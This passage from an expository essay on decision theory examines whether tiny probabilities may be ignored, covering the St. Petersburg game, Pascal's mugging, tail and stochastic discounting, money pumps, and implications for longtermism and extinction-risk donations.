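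Monton holds that each person sets their own threshold. The French mathematician Condorcet had looked for an objective one. He set it at 1/144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day and a 37-year-old man's. Monton's threshold is far lower, about one in 2 quadrillion, because he regards fifty tails in a row as negligible. Everyday risks still count at that level, but so do fifty terms of the St. Petersburg game. The resulting price of 25 units is still too high.

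Monton's threshold does protect Pascal's wallet, but only just. Pascal gives a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word, which is a fifth of the threshold. But he gives a one in a quadrillion chance that the man has the powers at all, which is above it. If Pascal were sure that a man with such powers would keep his word, he would have to pay. His decision therefore depends on a factor of ten in a number he made up on the spot. Kosonen adds that a personal threshold may suit a person's own choices but fits badly with ethics, where the question is which gamble is better.

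### What people pay for shortened games

To look for a probability threshold in people's choices, Neugebauer asked how much they would pay for versions of the St. Petersburg game cut off at different lengths, and so with different largest payoffs. In a first study, all versions that allowed more than six tails in a row received the same bids. Neugebauer concludes that people neglect outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less. In two further studies, designed to find the point at which bids stop changing, games with probabilities below 1/16 and top payoffs above 16 euros all received the same distribution of bids.

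If we use these results as thresholds, the full game is worth 2.5 units when we ignore outcomes with probabilities of 1/64 and below, and 2 units when we ignore those below 1/16. Nicolas Bernoulli calculated the same two prices in 1732 and 1728 respectively, so he seems to have judged well what people will pay.

Cramer's square-root rule could also explain the flat bids, without any neglect of small probabilities. Neugebauer assumes that everyone cares about winning more than 16 euros, which rules out a cap like Cramer's but not the square-root rule. Under that rule, a player with no other money would value a six-toss game at about 2.2 units and the unlimited game at 2.9. Bids would have to be quite precise to distinguish a difference of 0.7 from none.

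Even if people do neglect these outcomes, that only describes how they bid when a few euros are at stake, and nobody can safely apply the same threshold elsewhere. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. Someone who ignored everything below 1/64 would ignore that risk and have no reason to wear a seat belt. Neugebauer calls the neglect "boundedly rational", meaning a reasonable shortcut for people with limited powers of calculation. A shortcut can be reasonable because it saves effort and usually does little harm, but that doesn't justify using it where the harm is serious. Neugebauer himself suggests that neglecting small probabilities may have made great disasters more likely.

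### Ten thousand irrelevant tickets

Smith's and Monton's rules both require a list of outcomes whose probabilities the chooser can compare with the threshold. The partition problem is that the same gamble can have many such lists.

Suppose the St. Petersburg player also draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 10,000, which has no effect on the prize. The most probable outcomes, such as "heads on the first toss and ticket 4,217", now each have a probability of 1/20,000. With a threshold of 1/10,000, every outcome is negligible, so none remains for calculating the game's value.

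Smaller details also change the price, but by less. If the player notes the result of one extra coin toss, every probability halves, a term drops out, and the price falls from 6.5 to 6. Twelve extra tosses leave only the games that end at once, which gives a price of 1, and a thirteenth removes those games too.

Grouping outcomes together has the opposite effect. The game has a 1/8,192 chance of reaching the fourteenth toss, so "a prize of 8,192 units or more" has a probability above the threshold when it counts as one outcome. The average prize within that outcome is infinite, so the price of the game is infinite too.

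Smith's threshold is flexible, so a chooser can lower it until some outcomes are no longer ignored. But in the game with tickets, lowering it to 1/20,000 leaves only first-toss wins, and the price is 1 unit. Restoring the price of 6.5 units requires a threshold of one in 100 million, ten thousand times lower than the original. The only reason to choose that figure is that the tickets don't matter, and in that case it would be simpler to leave them out.

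Kosonen considers doing this by counting two outcomes as different only if the chooser prefers one to the other. Someone who likes an apple as much as a dollar would treat the two as one outcome. Ticket numbers then no longer make outcomes different, and prizes of 8,192 or more can no longer be lumped into one outcome, because the player prefers some of them to others.

A small change to the payoffs defeats this repair. Suppose each ticket also pays a millionth of a unit times its number, so that the best ticket adds a hundredth of a unit. The player now slightly prefers each ticket to the one before it, so all the outcomes differ again and each has a probability below 1/10,000. In Kosonen's own example, a dart lands on a board where each point has a different value. Every point may have a probability of zero, so no lower threshold could help.

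### Cutting the tails

Judging outcomes one at a time causes a further problem, because a person who ignores an outcome completely doesn't care whether it gets better or worse. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that such a person is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a much worse one. Such a person would also see no advantage in a free ticket with a negligible chance of winning a million dollars.

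An obvious fix is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Kosonen shows that it is not enough. Take a threshold of 3% and two gambles:

| | Chance of $100 | Chance of $10 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Gamble B | 2% | 49% | 49% |

Suppose gambles A and B differ only in that, with a probability of 1%, B pays $100 where A pays $10. B is clearly better. But the chance of $100 is below 3% in both gambles, so the chooser ignores that outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities. A is then worth $5.05 and B only $5.00, so there is no tie to break. He picks the worse gamble because raising the prize from $10 to $100 moved that 1% chance into the outcome he ignores.

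Another approach is to drop improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, so that the chooser ignores the same events in both gambles. This gives the right answer in the example, but what counts as a single state again depends on the description, and comparing gambles two at a time can produce circular preferences.

Tail discounting, which Kosonen takes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, uses cumulative probabilities. The chooser ranks the outcomes from worst to best and keeps an outcome only if there is a non-negligible chance of doing at least that well and a non-negligible chance of doing at least that badly. The chooser then rescales the remaining probabilities. Kosonen's formal version also trims the probability of the last outcome kept at each end, so that each tail loses exactly the threshold amount. In the example, the chooser takes 3% off each end of both gambles.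 Each gamble is then worth about $5.11, and the tiebreaker correctly favours B.

A related rule, stochastic discounting, keeps the improbable prizes but lowers them to the largest prize that the player has a non-negligible chance of reaching or exceeding. This is like Cramer's ceiling on the value of money, except that this ceiling depends on probability. The table gives the value of the St. Petersburg game under these rules at a threshold of 1/10,000.

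| Rule | What happens from the fourteenth toss on | Price of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes judged singly | All dropped | 6.5 |
| Tail discounting, without trimming | Fourteenth kept, the rest dropped | 7 |
| Tail discounting, with trimming | Part of the fourteenth kept, the rest dropped | 6.68 |
| Stochastic discounting | All count as paying 8,192 | 7.5 |

The second row includes the fourteenth toss because the chance of reaching it is 1/8,192, although the chance of stopping there is half that.

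Trimming is needed to solve the partition problem. Without it, the game is worth 7 units, and adding the tickets with their tiny bonuses reduces that to about 6.7, because the player now ranks the fourteenth-toss outcomes and loses the best of them. With trimming, the game is worth about 6.7 with or without the tickets. Trimming also solves the dart problem, because only the best and worst small regions of the board drop out.

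The threshold is just as arbitrary under tail discounting as before. If the prizes are 1, 4, 16 and so on, the trimmed rule values the game at about 5,580 units, while judging each outcome separately gives 4,095.5. The banker who sells the original game is no better protected than before, because his ruinous losses are now in the tail he ignores.

The mugger can also succeed against tail discounting, which ignores his promise of a thousand quadrillion happy days only if Pascal sees a negligible chance of any outcome at least that good. Kosonen notes that someone who sees a non-negligible chance of Heaven already gives such an outcome more than a negligible chance, so the mugger's offer counts in full. Bostrom's Pascal is such a person, since he tells the mugger that he is trying to be a good Christian.

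Kosonen's remedy is to measure gains and losses against a baseline, in this case keeping the wallet. Pascal asks how much better or worse off paying would leave him in each state of the world, and cuts the tails of those differences. His hope of Heaven is the same whether he pays or not, so it cancels out, and he can ignore the mugger's promise. But this kind of comparison ignores the risks he already faces. Kosonen points out that stochastic discounting with the same kind of baseline must sometimes favour a gamble that gives a lower chance of reaching some levels of value and no higher chance of reaching any other.

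## Objections from consistency and the replies, 2016–2026

Suppose two pills cure a headache equally well, but one has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing the patient. A patient who uses Buffon's threshold of 1/10,000 ignores that chance and has no reason to prefer the safe pill. He violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Monton replies by letting dominance break ties, so the patient takes the safe pill.

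This only works when the tie is exact. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it still gives implausible results when one option almost dominates the other. If the safe pill costs a cent more, the patient has no tie to break, and he accepts a 1 in 20,000 chance of death to save a cent, which means he values his life at less than $200.

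How much this matters depends on the threshold. At Monton's threshold of about one in 2 quadrillion, even a risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to about four millionths of an expected death, so ignoring it does little harm. But with a threshold that low, the price of the St. Petersburg game is still 25 units.

### A thousand crossings

Small risks can also add up. Suppose a man who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 can save a minute by running across a railway line, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being killed, so he runs. If he does this 1,000 times, his chance of being killed is about 39%, although each risk was below his threshold. Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about repeated choices in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson criticised the similar rule that risk managers use.

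Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate similar choices together. The man should consider the whole habit of running across the line, which carries a 39% chance of death, far above his threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies the same reasoning to seatbelts. Someone who buckles up for a 500-mile drive may be following a general commitment that reduces their lifetime risk, without calculating the risk of that drive.

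The reply is sensible, but it makes the value of a choice depend on which other choices we group it with. A player with a threshold of 1/10,000 who intends to play the St. Petersburg game once keeps thirteen terms and values the game at 6.5 units. If he intends to play 1,000 times, the chance that at least one game ends at the twenty-third toss is above his threshold, so he keeps twenty-three terms and values each game at 11.5. For a million games, he values each at 16.5. Buffon had noticed that average winnings depend on the number of games, but here the price of the first game depends on how many more the player intends to play.

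Grouping choices also requires people to stick to their plans. When the man has only two crossings left, the remaining risk is just under 1/1,000, so if he considers only those crossings, he will ignore it and run. To stay consistent, he has to count that risk because it was once part of a larger plan.

### Paying to keep a ticket

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits this kind of inconsistency. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic who prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer. This simple pump fails against someone who foresees all the offers, because he would accept the first swap and refuse the second, keeping a job he prefers to his original one. Gustafsson therefore requires that the victim know all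 the offers in advance, and he constructs pumps that work even then.

*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) applies a money pump to people who ignore small probabilities. For example, suppose a man ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and holds a ticket with a 1 in 600 chance of winning 100 units. He knows that if the ticket wins, a dealer will offer to swap the 100 units for a coin toss that pays 1,000 units on heads and nothing on tails. Before the draw, the dealer also offers to cancel the later swap for a twentieth of a unit.

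The man reasons backwards. If he wins, he will take the coin toss, since it is worth 500 units on average. Refusing the dealer's first offer therefore gives him a 1 in 1,200 chance of 1,000 units, which he values at nothing because the chance is below his threshold. Paying to cancel the swap gives him a 1 in 600 chance of 100 units, which is above his threshold and worth about a sixth of a unit, so he pays. But he could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers, and he is a twentieth of a unit poorer whether or not it wins.

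He violates the Independence axiom, under which someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, if he gets the same thing otherwise. The man prefers the coin toss to 100 units, but he prefers a 1 in 600 chance of 100 units to a 1 in 600 chance of the coin toss. Multiplying by 1/600 pushes the probability of the coin toss's prize below the threshold but leaves the probability of the 100 units above it. Kosonen shows that tail discounting and stochastic discounting violate Independence in the same way.

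The man can avoid this loss by treating each offer as if it were the last. He then refuses to pay, because he ignores the later swap when he values his ticket. But a dealer can reverse the order of the offers. The man starts with a 1 in 600 chance at the coin toss, which he thinks worthless, and pays a twentieth of a unit to change the prize to a sure 100 units. If he wins, he swaps the 100 units back for the coin toss. He again ends up with what he had at the start, less the fee.

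He could also resolve in advance to keep the 100 units, and then do so. Kosonen accepts that this is bearable here, but not when the improbable outcome is a loss. Suppose the man has a 499 in 500 chance of gaining a cent. In the remaining case he must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 49% chance of catastrophe and a 51% chance of a cent. At the start, the probability of catastrophe under the plan to gamble is 0.00098, just below the threshold, while the extra chance of a cent is 0.00102, just above it, so his best plan is to take the gamble. If he is resolute and the choice arises, he will accept a 49% chance of catastrophe, however bad, for a 51% chance of a cent.

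Kosonen also tries other rules. One forbids any choice that leads to a plan the man would reject if he could pick freely among all plans, but both of his choices lead to such a plan, so the rule forbids both and can't help him choose. Another forbids him to pay for what he could keep for free. The dealer avoids this rule by slightly changing the odds on the ticket he sells, so the man is no longer buying exactly what he had.

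A defender may say that the man never had the option of keeping his ticket for free, because he knew that he would accept the later swap. Gustafsson replies to this kind of objection that the argument is aimed at the preferences that make the free option unreachable. That seems right, but it is less clear that the pump supports the other side, since Kosonen notes that people who maximize expected utility with no upper limit on utility can also be money-pumped in cases with infinitely many outcomes. The 49% gamble is more damaging because it requires no dealer. Even someone who is not resolute would bind himself to it in advance if he could.

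### Two risks, three options

Some gambles, such as a lottery with a million different prizes, have only improbable outcomes, and nobody thinks we should ignore all those outcomes. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that anyone who discounts small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore, and that any such procedure leads to either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences.

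A case with cyclic preferences is easy to construct. Suppose an agent compares options two at a time and ignores any difference with a probability below 1/1,000. Events 1 and 2 cannot both happen.

| | Event 1 (probability 0.0006) | Event 2 (probability 0.0006) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take one risk | Catastrophe | +1 | +1 |
| Take both risks | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | +2 |

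Taking one risk is better than taking neither, because its 0.0006 probability of catastrophe is below the threshold and is ignored. Taking both is better than taking one, because the added catastrophe is just as improbable. But taking neither is better than taking both, because the combined probability of catastrophe is 0.0012, which is above the threshold. The railway crossing example has the same problem, with a thousand crossings instead of two risks.

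Tail discounting avoids the cycle by giving each gamble its own value. It ranks taking one risk first, taking neither second and taking both last. But it can also require fanatical choices. Suppose Pascal already gives Heaven a probability of exactly 1/1,000, whatever he does. If the threshold is also 1/1,000, Heaven fills the entire upper tail that he ignores, so the next-best outcome counts in full, however improbable it is. He would then give up any sure good for a one in a googol chance of a large enough reward short of Heaven.

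Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the situation brings back either the fanatical verdicts or the cycles. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney reaches a similar result from very plausible principles. Under these principles, a person who rejects fanaticism can make a series of choices and end up with something he considers worse than what he started with.

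### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

These objections all concern people who use a threshold, but Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a difficulty with doing without one. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each deal multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 deals, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night.

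The man can respond in three ways. He can accept every deal and the result, which is fanaticism. He can refuse some deal even though it offers a prize ten times larger at almost the same probability. Or he can say that each deal is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means that "better than" is not transitive. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to take the third way, but they think readers could fairly become more sympathetic to it.

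Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold eventually refuses one of the devil's deals. With Buffon's threshold of 1/10,000, he accepts the first 9,205 and refuses the next, however much the devil raises the prize. The refusal looks arbitrary, and it comes late, because by then he has traded a certain year of life for a chance of just over 1 in 10,000. With Monton's threshold, he would accept some 35,000 deals. Close to the threshold, he also cares enormously about tiny changes in probability. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher.

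They also show that what happens in distant places can affect the choice. Suppose there is a chance just below the threshold that some number of people live in a galaxy we cannot affect. If the galaxy is empty, one project has a tiny chance of adding the same number of people here, just large enough to lift the total chance of that many lives over the threshold. A rival project would create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but only if the distant people exist. Someone who applies the threshold to the total number of lives prefers the first project, because the second leaves the chance of any lives at all below the threshold. Measuring gains against a baseline, as Kosonen suggested for Pascal, avoids this but brings back that method's problems.

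The fanatic has equally serious problems. If the St. Petersburg prizes are in utility, she values the game above every prize it can pay, so she would give back whatever she had just won to play again. She also cannot rank one unplayed game above another identical one, even though she would prefer the first to any result of the second. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who accepts fanaticism, transitivity and a basic dominance principle must value some gamble above every prize it can pay, even if she does not maximize expected utility.

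Fanaticism also leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward beats any sure good, then so does the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost certain infinite rewards are impossible, and that can spend its resources on a utopia or on research into such rewards. If its members are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue as evidence against infinite rewards accumulates, because they never become completely certain.

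Someone who rejects fanaticism may still end up making fanatical choices. Suppose she is unsure which theory of value is right and handles this doubt by maximizing expected utility across the theories. Her overall utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory. If utility has no upper limit in even one theory, neither does the sum, so her choices are fanatical however little she believes that theory. Beckstead and Thomas say one could take this as an objection to handling moral doubt this way.

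### A threshold from what we do not know

A threshold might seem less arbitrary if it were derived instead of chosen. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) derives something close to a threshold from our uncertainty about everything we do not affect. It replaces expected value with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance for at least one level.

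Stochastic dominance by itself settles very little. For example, a sure unit gives the better chance of getting at least 1 unit, and a 1 in 50 chance of 100 units gives the better chance of getting at least 100, so neither dominates. But suppose that what matters is the total value in the world, and we are very unsure what it is. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* gives the example of an unexplored part of the galaxy that might contain huge amounts of suffering or happiness. The sure unit no longer guarantees that the total reaches any particular level, and a gamble with a higher expected value can give a better chance of reaching every level.

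Suppose the background total follows a double exponential curve, which falls at a constant proportional rate on both sides of its peak, with an average deviation of 1,000 units. A chance p of winning N units then dominates one unit for certain exactly when p is at least the threshold (1 − e^(−1/1000)) / (1 − e^(−N/1000)).

| Prize | Probability needed to match a sure unit in expected value | Probability needed to dominate it |
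|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/95 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/632 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | about 1/1,000 |
| 1 million | 1/1,000,000 | about 1/1,000 |

For small prizes the two columns nearly agree. For large prizes the required probability stops falling at about 1/1,000, because a prize much larger than the background uncertainty already lifts the total past almost any relevant level, so enlarging it hardly helps. On the same assumptions, the St. Petersburg game dominates any sure sum up to about 5.6 units. Above that price, people may play or refuse. Making the background a thousand times more uncertain raises this limit only to about 10.5 units.

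These prices are sensible, and reaching them didn't require choosing a probability to ignore. But they depend on the shape of the background distribution. If it is a bell curve, whose tails fall off faster, the game dominates no sum above 1 unit. The threshold also depends on the amount at stake and the size of the background. Pascal would give up one happy day for a one in 10 quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If he cares about everyone's happiness, and his uncertainty about the world's total is well above 10 quadrillion happy days, then under the double exponential distribution paying the mugger dominates keeping the wallet. A population of today's size would live through 10 quadrillion days in about 3,300 years, so his uncertainty could easily be that large.

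Another approach is to ignore possibilities because they are far-fetched rather than because they are improbable. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that rational people may ignore outlandish possibilities. He contrasts a shifty man who promises to use magic to prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is rarely fine-grained enough to fix a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, so rounding it down to zero is sometimes reasonable.

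Both ideas work well for Pascal's mugging, where Pascal made up the probability of the mugger's claim on the spot. They help much less with the St. Petersburg game, because thirty tails in a row is not outlandish and its probability is known exactly.

### Does the far future still count?

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally because so many people may live in it. Critics complain that longtermism relies on tiny chances of affecting those people, so if people may ignore tiny chances, they might seem free to ignore the far future too.

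The risk of human extinction is not negligible on the usual estimates, and under tail discounting extinction does not fall in the ignored tail as long as there are reasonable chances of both better and worse outcomes. The future also does not have to be enormous for reducing extinction risk to save more lives in expectation than a global health donation. A *Summary* of the paper reports Kosonen's estimate that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives, while the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. If humanity lasts another 87,000 years on Earth at a population of 11 billion, about 12 trillion people will live in that time, and the second donation saves 1,200 lives in expectation.

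The harder problem is that 1 in 10 billion is itself tiny, far below Buffon's threshold though well above Monton's. Kosonen replies that donors should consider what they can achieve together. If an asteroid is approaching and each of many cheap defences has only a minute chance of stopping it, ignoring each chance separately would mean launching none, even if launching all of them would almost certainly work. By a conservative estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That is still below Buffon's threshold, though it matches the one Daniel Bernoulli suggested to him.

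This extends the reply to the railway crossing from one person's choices to those of many people, and it is weaker here because the man at the railway controls all thousand crossings, while a donor controls only her own money. A commenter on the summary asks why she should care about the probability that a whole group makes a difference when she cannot decide what the others do. A donor who ignores small chances needs an answer, unlike one who simply multiplies her own small chance by the number of lives at stake.
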